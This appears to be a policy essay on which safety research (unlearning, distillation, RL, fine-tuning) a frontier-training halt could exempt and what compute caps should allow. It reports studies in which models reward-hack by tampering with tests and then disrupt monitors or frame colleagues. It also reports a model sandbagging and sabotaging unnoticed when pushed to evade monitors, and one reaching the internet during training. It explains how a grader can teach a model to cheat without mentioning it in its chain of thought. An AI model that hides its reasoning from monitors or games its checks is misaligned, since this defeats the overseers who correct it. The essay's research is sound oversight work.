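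The true compute requirement is probably higher, because Lee and colleagues count training steps and leave out the compute the teacher uses to produce the outputs that the student imitates. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds 2 FLOP per weight for each token to the usual 6, which brings the total to roughly the compute used in the original training. A weaker setting, with α at 0.6, needed between 20% and 35% of the pre-training data. On the illustrative model, that still takes at least 6×10^25 FLOP.

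A much smaller repair might fit under a cap, but the evidence for it is weak. Lee and colleagues tried one on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, using 0.015% as much data as its pre-training. The same fraction of the illustrative model's training would be about 4.5×10^22 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow with approval. With so little data, Gemma could recover only from mild damage. It became more resistant to relearning the WMDP material but lost about 5 points on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The overall trade-off was no better than with methods that use less compute. When the researchers set α to 0.6, Gemma's MMLU score fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

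Lee and colleagues expect AI companies to do better because they have more compute and the original training data. That may be true, but the strong results come from models with 100 to 300 million parameters, and nobody seems to have published a test on a model near the frontier.

An exemption for full-strength distillation would permit a frontier-scale training run during a halt on frontier training. The run would produce a new model nearly as capable as the halted one in every area except the one it was meant to forget. Inspectors would have to check throughout the run that the new model was being trained only to imitate its teacher. A more sensible rule would allow small trials of the method and require a separate decision for a full run.

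### Filtering the data before training

Developers can also keep a model ignorant by never training it on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove biology related to weapons. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. One version removed every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total. In another, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

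The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the main post-training method in the comparison, but taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology.

Filtering has limits too. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well, so a model with web access could look up much of what it had never learned. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

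Filtering the training data can't help a halted model, which has already learned the material. Filtering now would mean repeating the entire 3×10^26 FLOP of training on cleaner data. It is an option for the next model, if the halt allows one. It also helps researchers study unlearning, because they can compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly for this purpose.

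### Narrow and general capabilities

Unlearning is better suited to a halt triggered by a model's capability in biology than to one triggered by its general ability. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes removing the influence of particular training examples from removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. Removing the capability that triggered a halt requires the second, which is harder because the forget set can only be a sample of what must be removed.

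With dangerous viruses, the sample can at least be a good one, because the knowledge consists largely of precise facts from a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked for biology when other researchers had disappointing results filtering toxic language, a tendency that doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

The ability to automate AI research is much more diffuse, drawing on programming, mathematics, planning and reading papers. A forget set that covered all of these would cover most of what makes the model useful, including to alignment researchers. It would also be hard to tell whether the ability had gone. Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't work for a capability such as coding, because it needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and learning one programming skill usually helps with others.

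Computer hacking falls somewhere in between. The WMDP questions test a model's knowledge of attacks, and a model that lost all of that knowledge could still read unfamiliar code, find a mistake and keep trying until an attack worked. Unlearning might remove specialised techniques, but developers want to keep the underlying programming skill. If the model triggered the halt by escaping from its test environment, it isn't clear what researchers would try to remove.

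### Should an unlearned branch count as below the trigger?

On present evidence, an unlearned branch that passes the original test should not count as below the trigger, because the knowledge may still be in the weights. If the trigger exists because someone might steal the model or the developer might train it further, a safeguard that 16 steps of fine-tuning can remove offers very little protection. The branch should therefore have the same security and training limits as the reference copy.

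Unlearning may still make the branch safer to run. If people can only prompt the branch and can't change its weights, the dangerous knowledge is considerably harder to get. Che and colleagues' results support this. A regulator could reasonably give researchers wider access to run such a branch without treating its capability as gone.

A branch would count as below the trigger only if it stayed there after serious attempts to restore the capability. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model really lacks an ability. Some doubt would remain even then. Deeb and Roger concede that a model might store hidden facts in separate parts of its weights, in which case retraining on some of them might not reveal the others.

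An exemption that permits unlearning research therefore has to permit relearning trials, in which researchers deliberately restore the dangerous capability. A rule against any update that raises capability would prevent anyone from checking a developer's claim that unlearning worked. The trials don't need much compute. Even training the illustrative model on the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take only about 9×10^20 FLOP.

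A retraining trial could teach the model something new. In Che and colleagues' experiments, no unlearned model scored more than a point above the original's 70%, so relearning mostly restored what the model knew before. Longer training on real weapons research could make a halted model more capable than the reference copy. Deeb and Roger's design reduces this risk because researchers retrain the model on only part of the dangerous material and test it on the rest. However, to calculate a recovery rate, they must also give the same retraining to a branch that has not been through unlearning, and that branch may be the most dangerous one in the study.

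Researchers should run relearning trials, like experiments with planted flaws, mostly on older models. Lee and colleagues learned a lot by making small models forget Korean, a harmless capability. Only methods that have passed such trials need testing on the halted model.

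## Should reinforcement learning be allowed?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to exempt from a training halt than safety fine-tuning or unlearning. Developers get much of their newest models' capability from it, and the training program is the same whether the grader rewards honesty or a successful network attack. But some misbehaviour appears to start during RL, and a complete ban would make that misbehaviour harder to study. The best compromise is probably to do most RL research on smaller or older models, and to allow only short runs with approved graders and tasks on branches of the halted model.

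### The training loop

An RL run repeats three steps, often thousands of times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a typical version to train models in mathematics:

1. Attempt: the model receives 48 problems and writes 16 solutions to each, reasoning step by step.
2. Score: a grader gives every solution a number, the reward. In the simplest case this is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
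3. Update: the program compares each reward with the average for the same problem. It then adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison is a subtraction:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward for that problem

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Leaving aside some corrections for stability, the program multiplies each advantage by the log of the probability the model gave that attempt, and changes the weights to increase the total. Supervised fine-tuning is the same calculation with an advantage of 1 for every example. If all 16 solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

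Only the problems and the reward in this calculation depend on the researchers' purpose. The same program could train a model with a grader that gave 1 for admitting a failure and 0 for hiding it. An inspector who read the training code but saw neither the grader nor the problems would therefore learn very little about what the run was for.

RL also doesn't need anybody to write a correct answer. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is limited by what the people or models writing them can do. With RL, a halted model could learn to do something that no expert can demonstrate, as long as it occasionally succeeds and the grader can recognise success. Hacking suits this kind of training because a program can check whether an attack worked.

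### How much capability RL adds

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that after early results from a project called RLSlow, OpenAI became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. These models can now operate computers and carry out research projects.

RL compute has grown quickly since then. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 chip-hours of RL to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase between two generations of xAI's Grok. These figures are from 2025, and RL's share has probably grown since. Even 3.75% of the illustrative halted model's original compute would be about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, over a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

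Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how performance improves during RL, including a single run of 100,000. They found that the improvement usually follows an S-shaped curve:

share of the eventual gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one of their fits, B is about 2, so the model has made 1% of its eventual gain at a tenth of C_mid, 20% at half of C_mid, and 90% at three times C_mid.

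This seems to favour a compute cap, since very small runs would gain almost nothing. But the curve is a poor guide to short runs, because the researchers left roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours out of most fits to make them more stable. C_mid also depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, ranks model size as the most powerful of the four ways to get more from RL. A halted model is probably stronger than any model in these experiments, so a cap based on them could be too generous.

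It's also unclear how much of the gain is new ability. The steering experiments described earlier suggest that RL often teaches a model when to use skills it already has, which might have been found anyway with good elicitation. But Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, an experiment in which about 2,000 updates gave a small model strategies that its original version lacked. This disagreement may matter less for a halt than it seems, because a model that breaks into a network on every attempt is much more dangerous than one that succeeds once in fifty, even if both have the same underlying skills.

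### Misbehaviour that starts in RL

Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. For example, a model being trained on programming tasks might tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. If the tests pass, the training update makes the model more likely to tamper with tests again.

The main argument for allowing RL research is that reward hacking may lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported this. The researchers told a model about possible hacks, in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on Anthropic's coding tasks. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

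Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether this would happen outside Anthropic. They couldn't use Claude's weights or Anthropic's training system, so they repeated the experiment on four open models: two Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The grader gave 4 points when a program passed its tests, whether the model had solved the problem or cheated, and 1 point for correctly formatted reasoning.

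In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most runs. In a second version, the researchers trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing the hacks, then ran RL without hints. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. A third version, which the researchers ran by accident, combined the documents with the hints in the prompt and produced their most seriously misaligned models.

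The researchers then tested for misbehaviour unrelated to the coding tasks. The table gives results for some of the runs in which models learned to hack, including the one with the highest overall misalignment. The overall rate is an average over six tests.

| Model | Source of the hacks | Overall misalignment | Disrupted a monitor | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
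| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents and prompt | 14.8% | 2% | 71% |

These results only partly support Anthropic's. The models reliably learned to hack when the prompt described how, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. In the Olmo models, most of it came from one test. The two Olmo 7B runs with documents alone differed only in their random starting conditions, yet one model framed a colleague far more often than the other. Golechha and colleagues trained control models with the same RL but no opportunity to hack. Olmo 32B was clearly worse than its control, but the comparison for Olmo 7B was less clear because its control had become somewhat misaligned too. In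 the combined version, gpt-oss-120b became less misaligned.

Researchers may be able to study some of the problem with ordinary fine-tuning instead of RL. Training on the documents alone made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b more misaligned, although Anthropic had seen no such effect in its own model. Researchers would still need RL to find out how a model discovers and learns a hack.

RL can also be part of the remedy. For example, the RL fix that He and colleagues proposed usually outlasted supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI had made alignment changes at many stages, from the pre-training data to the graders used in RL, so the RL changes may explain only part of the drop.

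GPT-6.1 Astra shows why an exemption is difficult. OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026 because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about its actions and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more RL and build future GPT-6 models from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An RL ban would prevent that repair, but the repaired model would also be OpenAI's next product, so a research exemption that allowed the whole process would allow continued development.

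### Training a model to hide its reasoning

Another objection to RL is that it can make a model harder to monitor. Monitors read a reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, for signs of cheating or sabotage. If the grader also punishes bad reasoning, those signs can become harder to detect.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point when a program passes its tests and subtracts 1 if the chain of thought mentions cheating. An honest failure scores 0, and so does a model that cheats and mentions it. A model that cheats without mentioning it scores 1. Training therefore favours silent cheating over both alternatives, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought loses the evidence it relied on.

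A model's reasoning can become less informative even when nobody grades it. In some of the runs by Golechha and colleagues, a model worked on a genuine solution in its chain of thought and then cheated. For Olmo 32B, this happened more often with a stronger KL penalty, a term that discourages RL from moving a model far from its starting point. The researchers treat the connection as a hypothesis. If it holds, using a strong KL penalty as a precaution could make cheating harder to see.

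Some evidence points the other way. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a discussion site, describes OpenAI's May 2026 disclosure that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several GPT-5 models during RL. OpenAI reportedly found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little damage, though the effect could also be hard to detect.

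Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Its system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. On a measure of how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, Astra scored 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, according to Forkast, a news site. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

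OpenAI points out that these were adversarial tests, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It has also found no sign of a hidden code in the model's reasoning. RL may not be the cause of the change. Forkast says Astra's new architecture makes its internal reasoning less legible, which could explain some of it. Even so, a research exemption should require researchers to re-test both a branch's capabilities and its monitorability after RL, because a branch that scores better on alignment tests may not be safer if it no longer reveals its reasoning.

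### OpenAI's conditions for large RL runs

In late September, during the broader pause, OpenAI published guidelines for RL on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those the nuclear and aviation industries use.

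The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and thezvi's article describe the main conditions:

- People and AI agents review the training data, and developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.
- Automated graders can't see the chain of thought.
- Developers test alignment and track whether the model recognises tests. Results past a set threshold block the run.
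- A monitoring system watches the run, alerts staff and can pause it automatically. Developers keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run, and staff record possible objections.

Monitoring was already in place for many runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. After a serious alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model reached the internet from a training run in September, the system raised an alert within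 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This is a sensible condition for any exempted RL, because a model in training may make thousands of attempts with its tools, and each is another chance to escape.

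Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, is to spend four months examining OpenAI's claim that its training "did not incentivize subversion", among other questions. It will have access to training data, records of changes to the training and copies of models saved along the way, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A similar review of a halted model would require no further training and could show whether its original RL had rewarded misbehaviour.

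thezvi likes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. For a research exemption there is a more basic gap. These conditions are about carrying out RL safely, and a run could meet every one of them while making the model much more capable.

### Four possible rules

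A research exemption could restrict whether researchers use RL, which models they use it on, what it rewards or how long it lasts.

| Rule | Research that could continue | How capability could still grow |
|---|---|---|
| No RL on the halted model | Reading the model, safety fine-tuning, studying copies saved during its training | Fine-tuning on attempts that a grader selected |
| RL only on smaller or older models | Most work on how reward hacking begins and how to detect it | Better RL methods for future models |
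| RL on the halted model with approved graders and tasks | Training for honesty and for staying within permission | Practice at the tasks themselves |
| RL on the halted model up to a step or compute limit | Short trials of any kind | Early gains, repeated across branches |

A ban on RL should also cover training on examples selected for success at a task. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful hacking attempts, for example, has much the same effect as RL, because it gives those attempts an advantage of 1 and ignores the rest. Under this ban, researchers could still learn something about how the halted model's behaviour developed. Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment in copies saved throughout one of their training runs, and a developer that had kept such copies of a halted model could do the same.

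Approved graders would help only if inspectors also approved the tasks. Suppose a run is meant to teach a model to admit when it has failed. A grader that also rewards success would make the model better at the task, while one that rewards only honesty might teach it to avoid difficult tasks, where there is more to admit. The run could instead compare only failed attempts with one another and reward those that describe the failure accurately. Because success would earn no reward, the run would teach the model much less about how to succeed. If the model triggered the halt by hacking, the tasks could come from another subject.

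Reward-hacking research doesn't fit this rule well, because it needs graders that a model can fool. It also needs a control. Golechha and colleagues trained their control models with ordinary RL on fairly difficult programming problems, having removed those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. If the experiment were run on a halted model, the control might gain more capability than the branch that learned to cheat.

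Compute is a better unit for a limit than the number of updates, because a developer could easily get around a cap on updates by making each one larger. In the standard setup used by Khatri and colleagues, each update uses 768 attempts of up to 14,336 tokens each. On the illustrative model, that takes up to 4.4×10^19 FLOP, counting both the attempts and the training, so about 230 updates would reach the MIRI draft's approval threshold. In their experiments, larger batches slowed early progress but led to a better final result.

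Short runs can also help a developer prepare for a long one. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000 accurately. Under a compute limit, a developer could use permitted runs to find out which method would work best once the halt ended.

### Do results from smaller models carry over?

Substituting a smaller model is the most attractive option if the findings also apply to the halted model. Some findings do transfer. The fixes that Anthropic's automated researchers developed worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the RL recipe that Khatri and colleagues built on an 8-billion-parameter model also worked on Llama 4 Scout. The second example shows a drawback under a halt, because better RL methods transfer just as safety findings do.

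Detailed findings transfer less well from small experiments to large ones. Khatri and colleagues found that the methods that perform best with little compute can do worse than others with more. With their full recipe, more precise arithmetic in the final layer made little difference to the smaller model but improved the larger one. The reward-hacking results also varied between models, though size can't be the only reason, since OpenAI had already post-trained the gpt-oss models.

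Newer models can also fail in ways that older ones do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, so the company paused access to it and wrote new tests based on what it had learned. Similarly, researchers who had studied only GPT-5.6 Sol would have underestimated how well Astra could control its chain of thought.

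Smaller models are therefore most useful for studying how a problem can arise and building tools to detect it, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often the halted model will misbehave or whether a fix will work on it. Golechha and colleagues observe that alignment researchers normally can't compare their artificially misaligned models with the dangerous future models they want to understand. A halt partly removes that limitation because the halted model already exists. Researchers could train a small model to cheat, build a detector for the cheating, and then test the detector on the reference copy, which would require no further RL.

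If the results disagree, the case for a short RL run on a branch is stronger. Researchers should have to show what they learned from the substitute and why it doesn't answer the question for the halted model. They would also submit the grader and tasks for approval, and pause at regular intervals to re-test the branch's monitorability and the capability that triggered the halt. The run would end if the branch exceeded the reference copy's capability score by more than the test's margin of error. The first re-test should come early, because nobody will know the halted model's C_mid in advance. With a B of 2, about 70% of the eventual gain occurs between half of C_mid and three times C_mid.

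## How large a training cap would the research need?

Most of the safety experiments described so far would take less than 10^21 FLOP per run on the illustrative halted model. A large programme of them would take a few times 10^23 FLOP in total, about a thousandth of the compute used for the original training. A cap of that size would prevent a developer from continuing large-scale training and calling it research, but it would not prevent capability gains, because some short runs that make a model much better at difficult tasks use no more compute than a typical safety run.

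### Fixed limits and shares

A cap can be a fixed number of FLOP or a share of the compute used to train the original model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four contain compute thresholds, but only Scher and colleagues' draft gives a number for post-training. Two of the other three would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP. The illustrative model used 3×10^26, so even if inspectors added all later training to that figure, the developer could use more than twice the original compute on later training before reaching the limit.

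For a single halted model, a cap set as a share of the original training compute is equivalent to a fixed number, so the choice matters only when one rule has to cover several models. With 10^23 FLOP, researchers could fine-tune the illustrative model on 33 billion tokens, but a model with ten times as many active parameters on only 3.3 billion, because each token takes more compute. Under a 1% cap, they could use 1% of each model's original token count, whatever the model's size. A fixed cap is therefore stricter on the biggest models, which is probably right if those are the most dangerous. It also doesn't require the developer to prove how much compute the original training took.

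Another option is to tie the limit to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examine this idea for deciding which models to regulate. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, while a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That stability would help a regulator with a limited staff, but the same method would work badly for a research cap because the cap would rise with each new largest run. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in frontier training compute. If other companies kept training, the halted model's research budget would grow at the same rate, for reasons unrelated to the research.

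### Adding up the runs

A cap on each run fails if researchers can start a new run where the last one ended. Suppose the limit is 10^23 FLOP per run, and a developer wants to give the illustrative model the same share of RL compute as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which would take about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The developer could do this in about 115 runs, each just under the limit and each starting from the previous run's weights. On 100,000 H100 chips at half speed, each run would take 34 minutes and the whole chain less than three days.

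Inspectors can prevent this by adding up compute along each branch's ancestry:

branch total = compute of its latest run + total of the branch it started from

The reference copy starts at zero. In this example, researchers have made four branches:

| Branch | Started from | Latest run | Branch total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reference copy | 4×10^22 | 4×10^22 |
| B | A | 3×10^22 | 7×10^22 |
| C | A | 5×10^22 | 9×10^22 |
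| D | Reference copy | 6×10^22 | 6×10^22 |

Under a branch cap of 10^23 FLOP, researchers could train D, but not C, for another 2×10^22 FLOP. The total for all the research is 1.8×10^23 FLOP, because A's run counts only once. Without an overall cap, a developer could make a thousand branches like D.

Researchers can also combine branches, for instance by adding the adapters from two branches to the same base. The combined branch has the training of both parents, so its total should include every run in either line. Combining B and D would give 1.3×10^23 FLOP, which is over the cap even though each parent is under it. The same problem arises if C generates D's training examples, since D then benefits from training outside its own ancestry.

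The *Appendixes* to Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* define training compute broadly. A fine-tuned model's total includes the base model's training, the fine-tuning and any computation that prepared the data. A distilled model's total includes the training of its teacher model. A recital in the EU's AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, similarly includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in cumulative compute.

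A research cap could adopt part of this. Counting data preparation is sensible, because researchers can use more compute writing and selecting examples than training on them. Counting all of a teacher model's training is less practical, because a single example written by a frontier model would then exhaust any plausible research cap. A separate rule about which models may write the examples would work better.

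The larger problem with Aguirre's method is that it leaves out discarded trial models. This makes sense for measuring what went into a finished model, but researchers also learn from failed trials. A developer could run thousands of them, keep the best recipe and report the compute of only one run. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of AI companies' research and development compute, and therefore proposes capping total research and development compute, with a limit on individual runs as a backstop. GPT-5's final training, for example, used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* considers it likely that GPT-5 used more once experiments are included.

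*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether regulators should count post-training compute. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving it out. They argue that fine-tuning adds too little to the total to matter, and that nobody can keep re-measuring a model that many companies fine-tune many times. Both arguments are reasonable for deciding which models to regulate, but they are weak under a halt, where the count starts at zero and the developer has to register every branch anyway.

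Their other argument, that any number in a research cap is partly a guess, is harder to answer. Nobody can yet look up how much capability 10^23 FLOP of post-training will add to a particular model. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, mostly describe pre-training, and the RL curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted predicts short runs poorly.

### What a budget buys

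Fine-tuning the illustrative model on 10^10 tokens would take 3×10^22 FLOP. RL on the same number of tokens would take 4×10^22 FLOP, at about 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Cap | Fine-tuning tokens | RL tokens | Fine-tuning runs of 10^8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.3×10^9 | 2.5×10^9 | 33 |
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI draft's limit per run) | 3.3×10^10 | 2.5×10^10 | 333 |
| 1% of original | 10^12 | 7.5×10^11 | 10,000 |
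| One third of original (EU threshold) | 3.3×10^13 | 2.5×10^13 | 333,000 |

The RL figures can change a lot with the method. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the number of attempts, their length, the number of updates and the compute for grading as parts of a single budget. If a grader as large as the halted model reads every attempt once, the compute rises from 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter. Without that grader, training on each attempt four times instead of once raises it from 8 to 26. A cap that counted only the updates would encourage researchers to generate a very large number of attempts and train on the best.

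Adapters, by contrast, lower the count. In ordinary training, about 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter are used to work out how each weight should change. Researchers who train only a small adapter can skip nearly all of that, which leaves about 4. A cap on actual operations would therefore let them train an adapter on 50% more text than they could use in full training. If adapters work as well as full training, the simplest correction is to count 6 FLOP per parameter for every kind of training.

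The safety studies from earlier sections look small compared with these budgets. The next table scales each study to the illustrative model by keeping its token count and changing the parameter count. For the work by He, Dubiński, Golechha and their colleagues, it assumes 1,000 tokens per example and one pass through the data.

| Experiment | FLOP on the illustrative model |
|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger: retraining to recover unlearned facts | 10^18 |
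| He and colleagues: correcting a cheating model | 3×10^18 |
| Dubiński and colleagues: 10,000 examples of good conduct | 3×10^19 |
| Chen and colleagues: one fix for one failure | 6×10^19 to 2×10^20 |
| Golechha and colleagues: 70,000 documents about reward hacks | 2×10^20 |
| O'Brien and colleagues: relearning from biology papers | 9×10^20 |
| Chen and colleagues: all 1,601 methods | 10^23 to 3×10^23 |

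These figures are rough. A much larger model might need fewer examples to change its behaviour, or a persistent failure might need many more. Every individual run in the table is below 10^21 FLOP. Only the search through 1,601 methods comes near the MIRI draft's limit, and researchers could do most of that search on smaller models.

A branch cap of 10^22 FLOP would allow runs ten times larger than any of these. It would also allow about 230 RL updates in Khatri and colleagues' setup, which should be enough for a short trial. An overall cap of 3×10^23 FLOP would cover even the full search by Chen and colleagues. Full-strength distillation after unlearning would exceed both caps.

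Preference training on a commercial scale wouldn't fit under the cap either. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that InstructGPT's fine-tuning took about 0.31% of the compute used in the original training. The same share of the illustrative model's training would be 9×10^23 FLOP, three times the overall cap. This matters little, because such training is hard to justify under an exemption anyway.

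RL is the main reason not to raise the branch cap to 10^23 FLOP. That budget would allow about 2,300 updates in Khatri and colleagues' setup, slightly more than ProRL used to teach a small model new strategies. The comparison is rough because batch sizes differ between the experiments, but 10^23 FLOP might be enough to teach a model something new.

### s1: a large gain from a thousand examples

A training cap is based on the assumption that a small amount of compute can add only a little capability. One of the clearest counterexamples is *s1* (2025), in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.

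The researchers collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two smaller models could solve. They chose 1,000 of the remaining examples, totalling 4.7 million tokens, across 50 subjects, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes through these examples.

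The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The standard formula gives about 4.5×10^18 FLOP, while an estimate from the running time, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, gives about 1.2×10^19 FLOP. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With forced longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
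| MATH500, competition mathematics | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

For the last column, the software adds the word "Wait" at inference when the model tries to stop thinking, so the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the apparent relationship between longer thinking and better scores comes from cutting the model's thinking short, which lowers the score, and not from extending it. That criticism doesn't affect the gain from fine-tuning. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 8 before fine-tuning and 15 after, and adding "Wait" raised the total by two more.

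The choice of data affected performance far more than the amount of training did. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, the AIME score was about 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced the Google model's reasoning with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and repeated the training on the same questions. Without forced longer thinking, the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. An inspector who checked only FLOP would have seen almost no difference between the two runs.

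Counting only the training run also omits most of the compute. The 59,000 written solutions averaged about 3,600 tokens of reasoning each, or roughly 2×10^8 tokens in total. A model the size of the illustrative one would have used 2×10^20 FLOP to write them, while fine-tuning the illustrative model on the chosen examples would take only 7×10^19 FLOP.

A halted model would probably gain less than Qwen did. It may already have had extensive reasoning training, and there may be no stronger model to write examples for it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* connects s1 with the hypothesis that a model acquires nearly all its abilities in pre-training and that post-training only teaches it how to present them. Barely half of the 1,000 solutions were correct, which supports this hypothesis because the model must have learned more from the style of reasoning than from the answers.

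As with preference training, the danger is greatest for a model that triggers a halt soon after pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gave models the same fine-tuning on puzzles after different amounts of pre-training. Among models of the same size, those with more pre-training consistently performed better after fine-tuning. These models were tiny by current standards, but the pattern suggests that a fine-tuning run that makes an old model a mediocre reasoner could make a new model a dangerous one. A cap based on experiments with older models may therefore be too high.

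### Measuring gains in units of compute

s1 shows a large gain on a few tests, but it's hard to say whether 23 points on a mathematics exam is worth more than 8 points on a science test. Davidson and colleagues deal with this by converting improvements into the extra training compute that would have produced them:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the same score. If fine-tuning makes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like an unmodified model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5.

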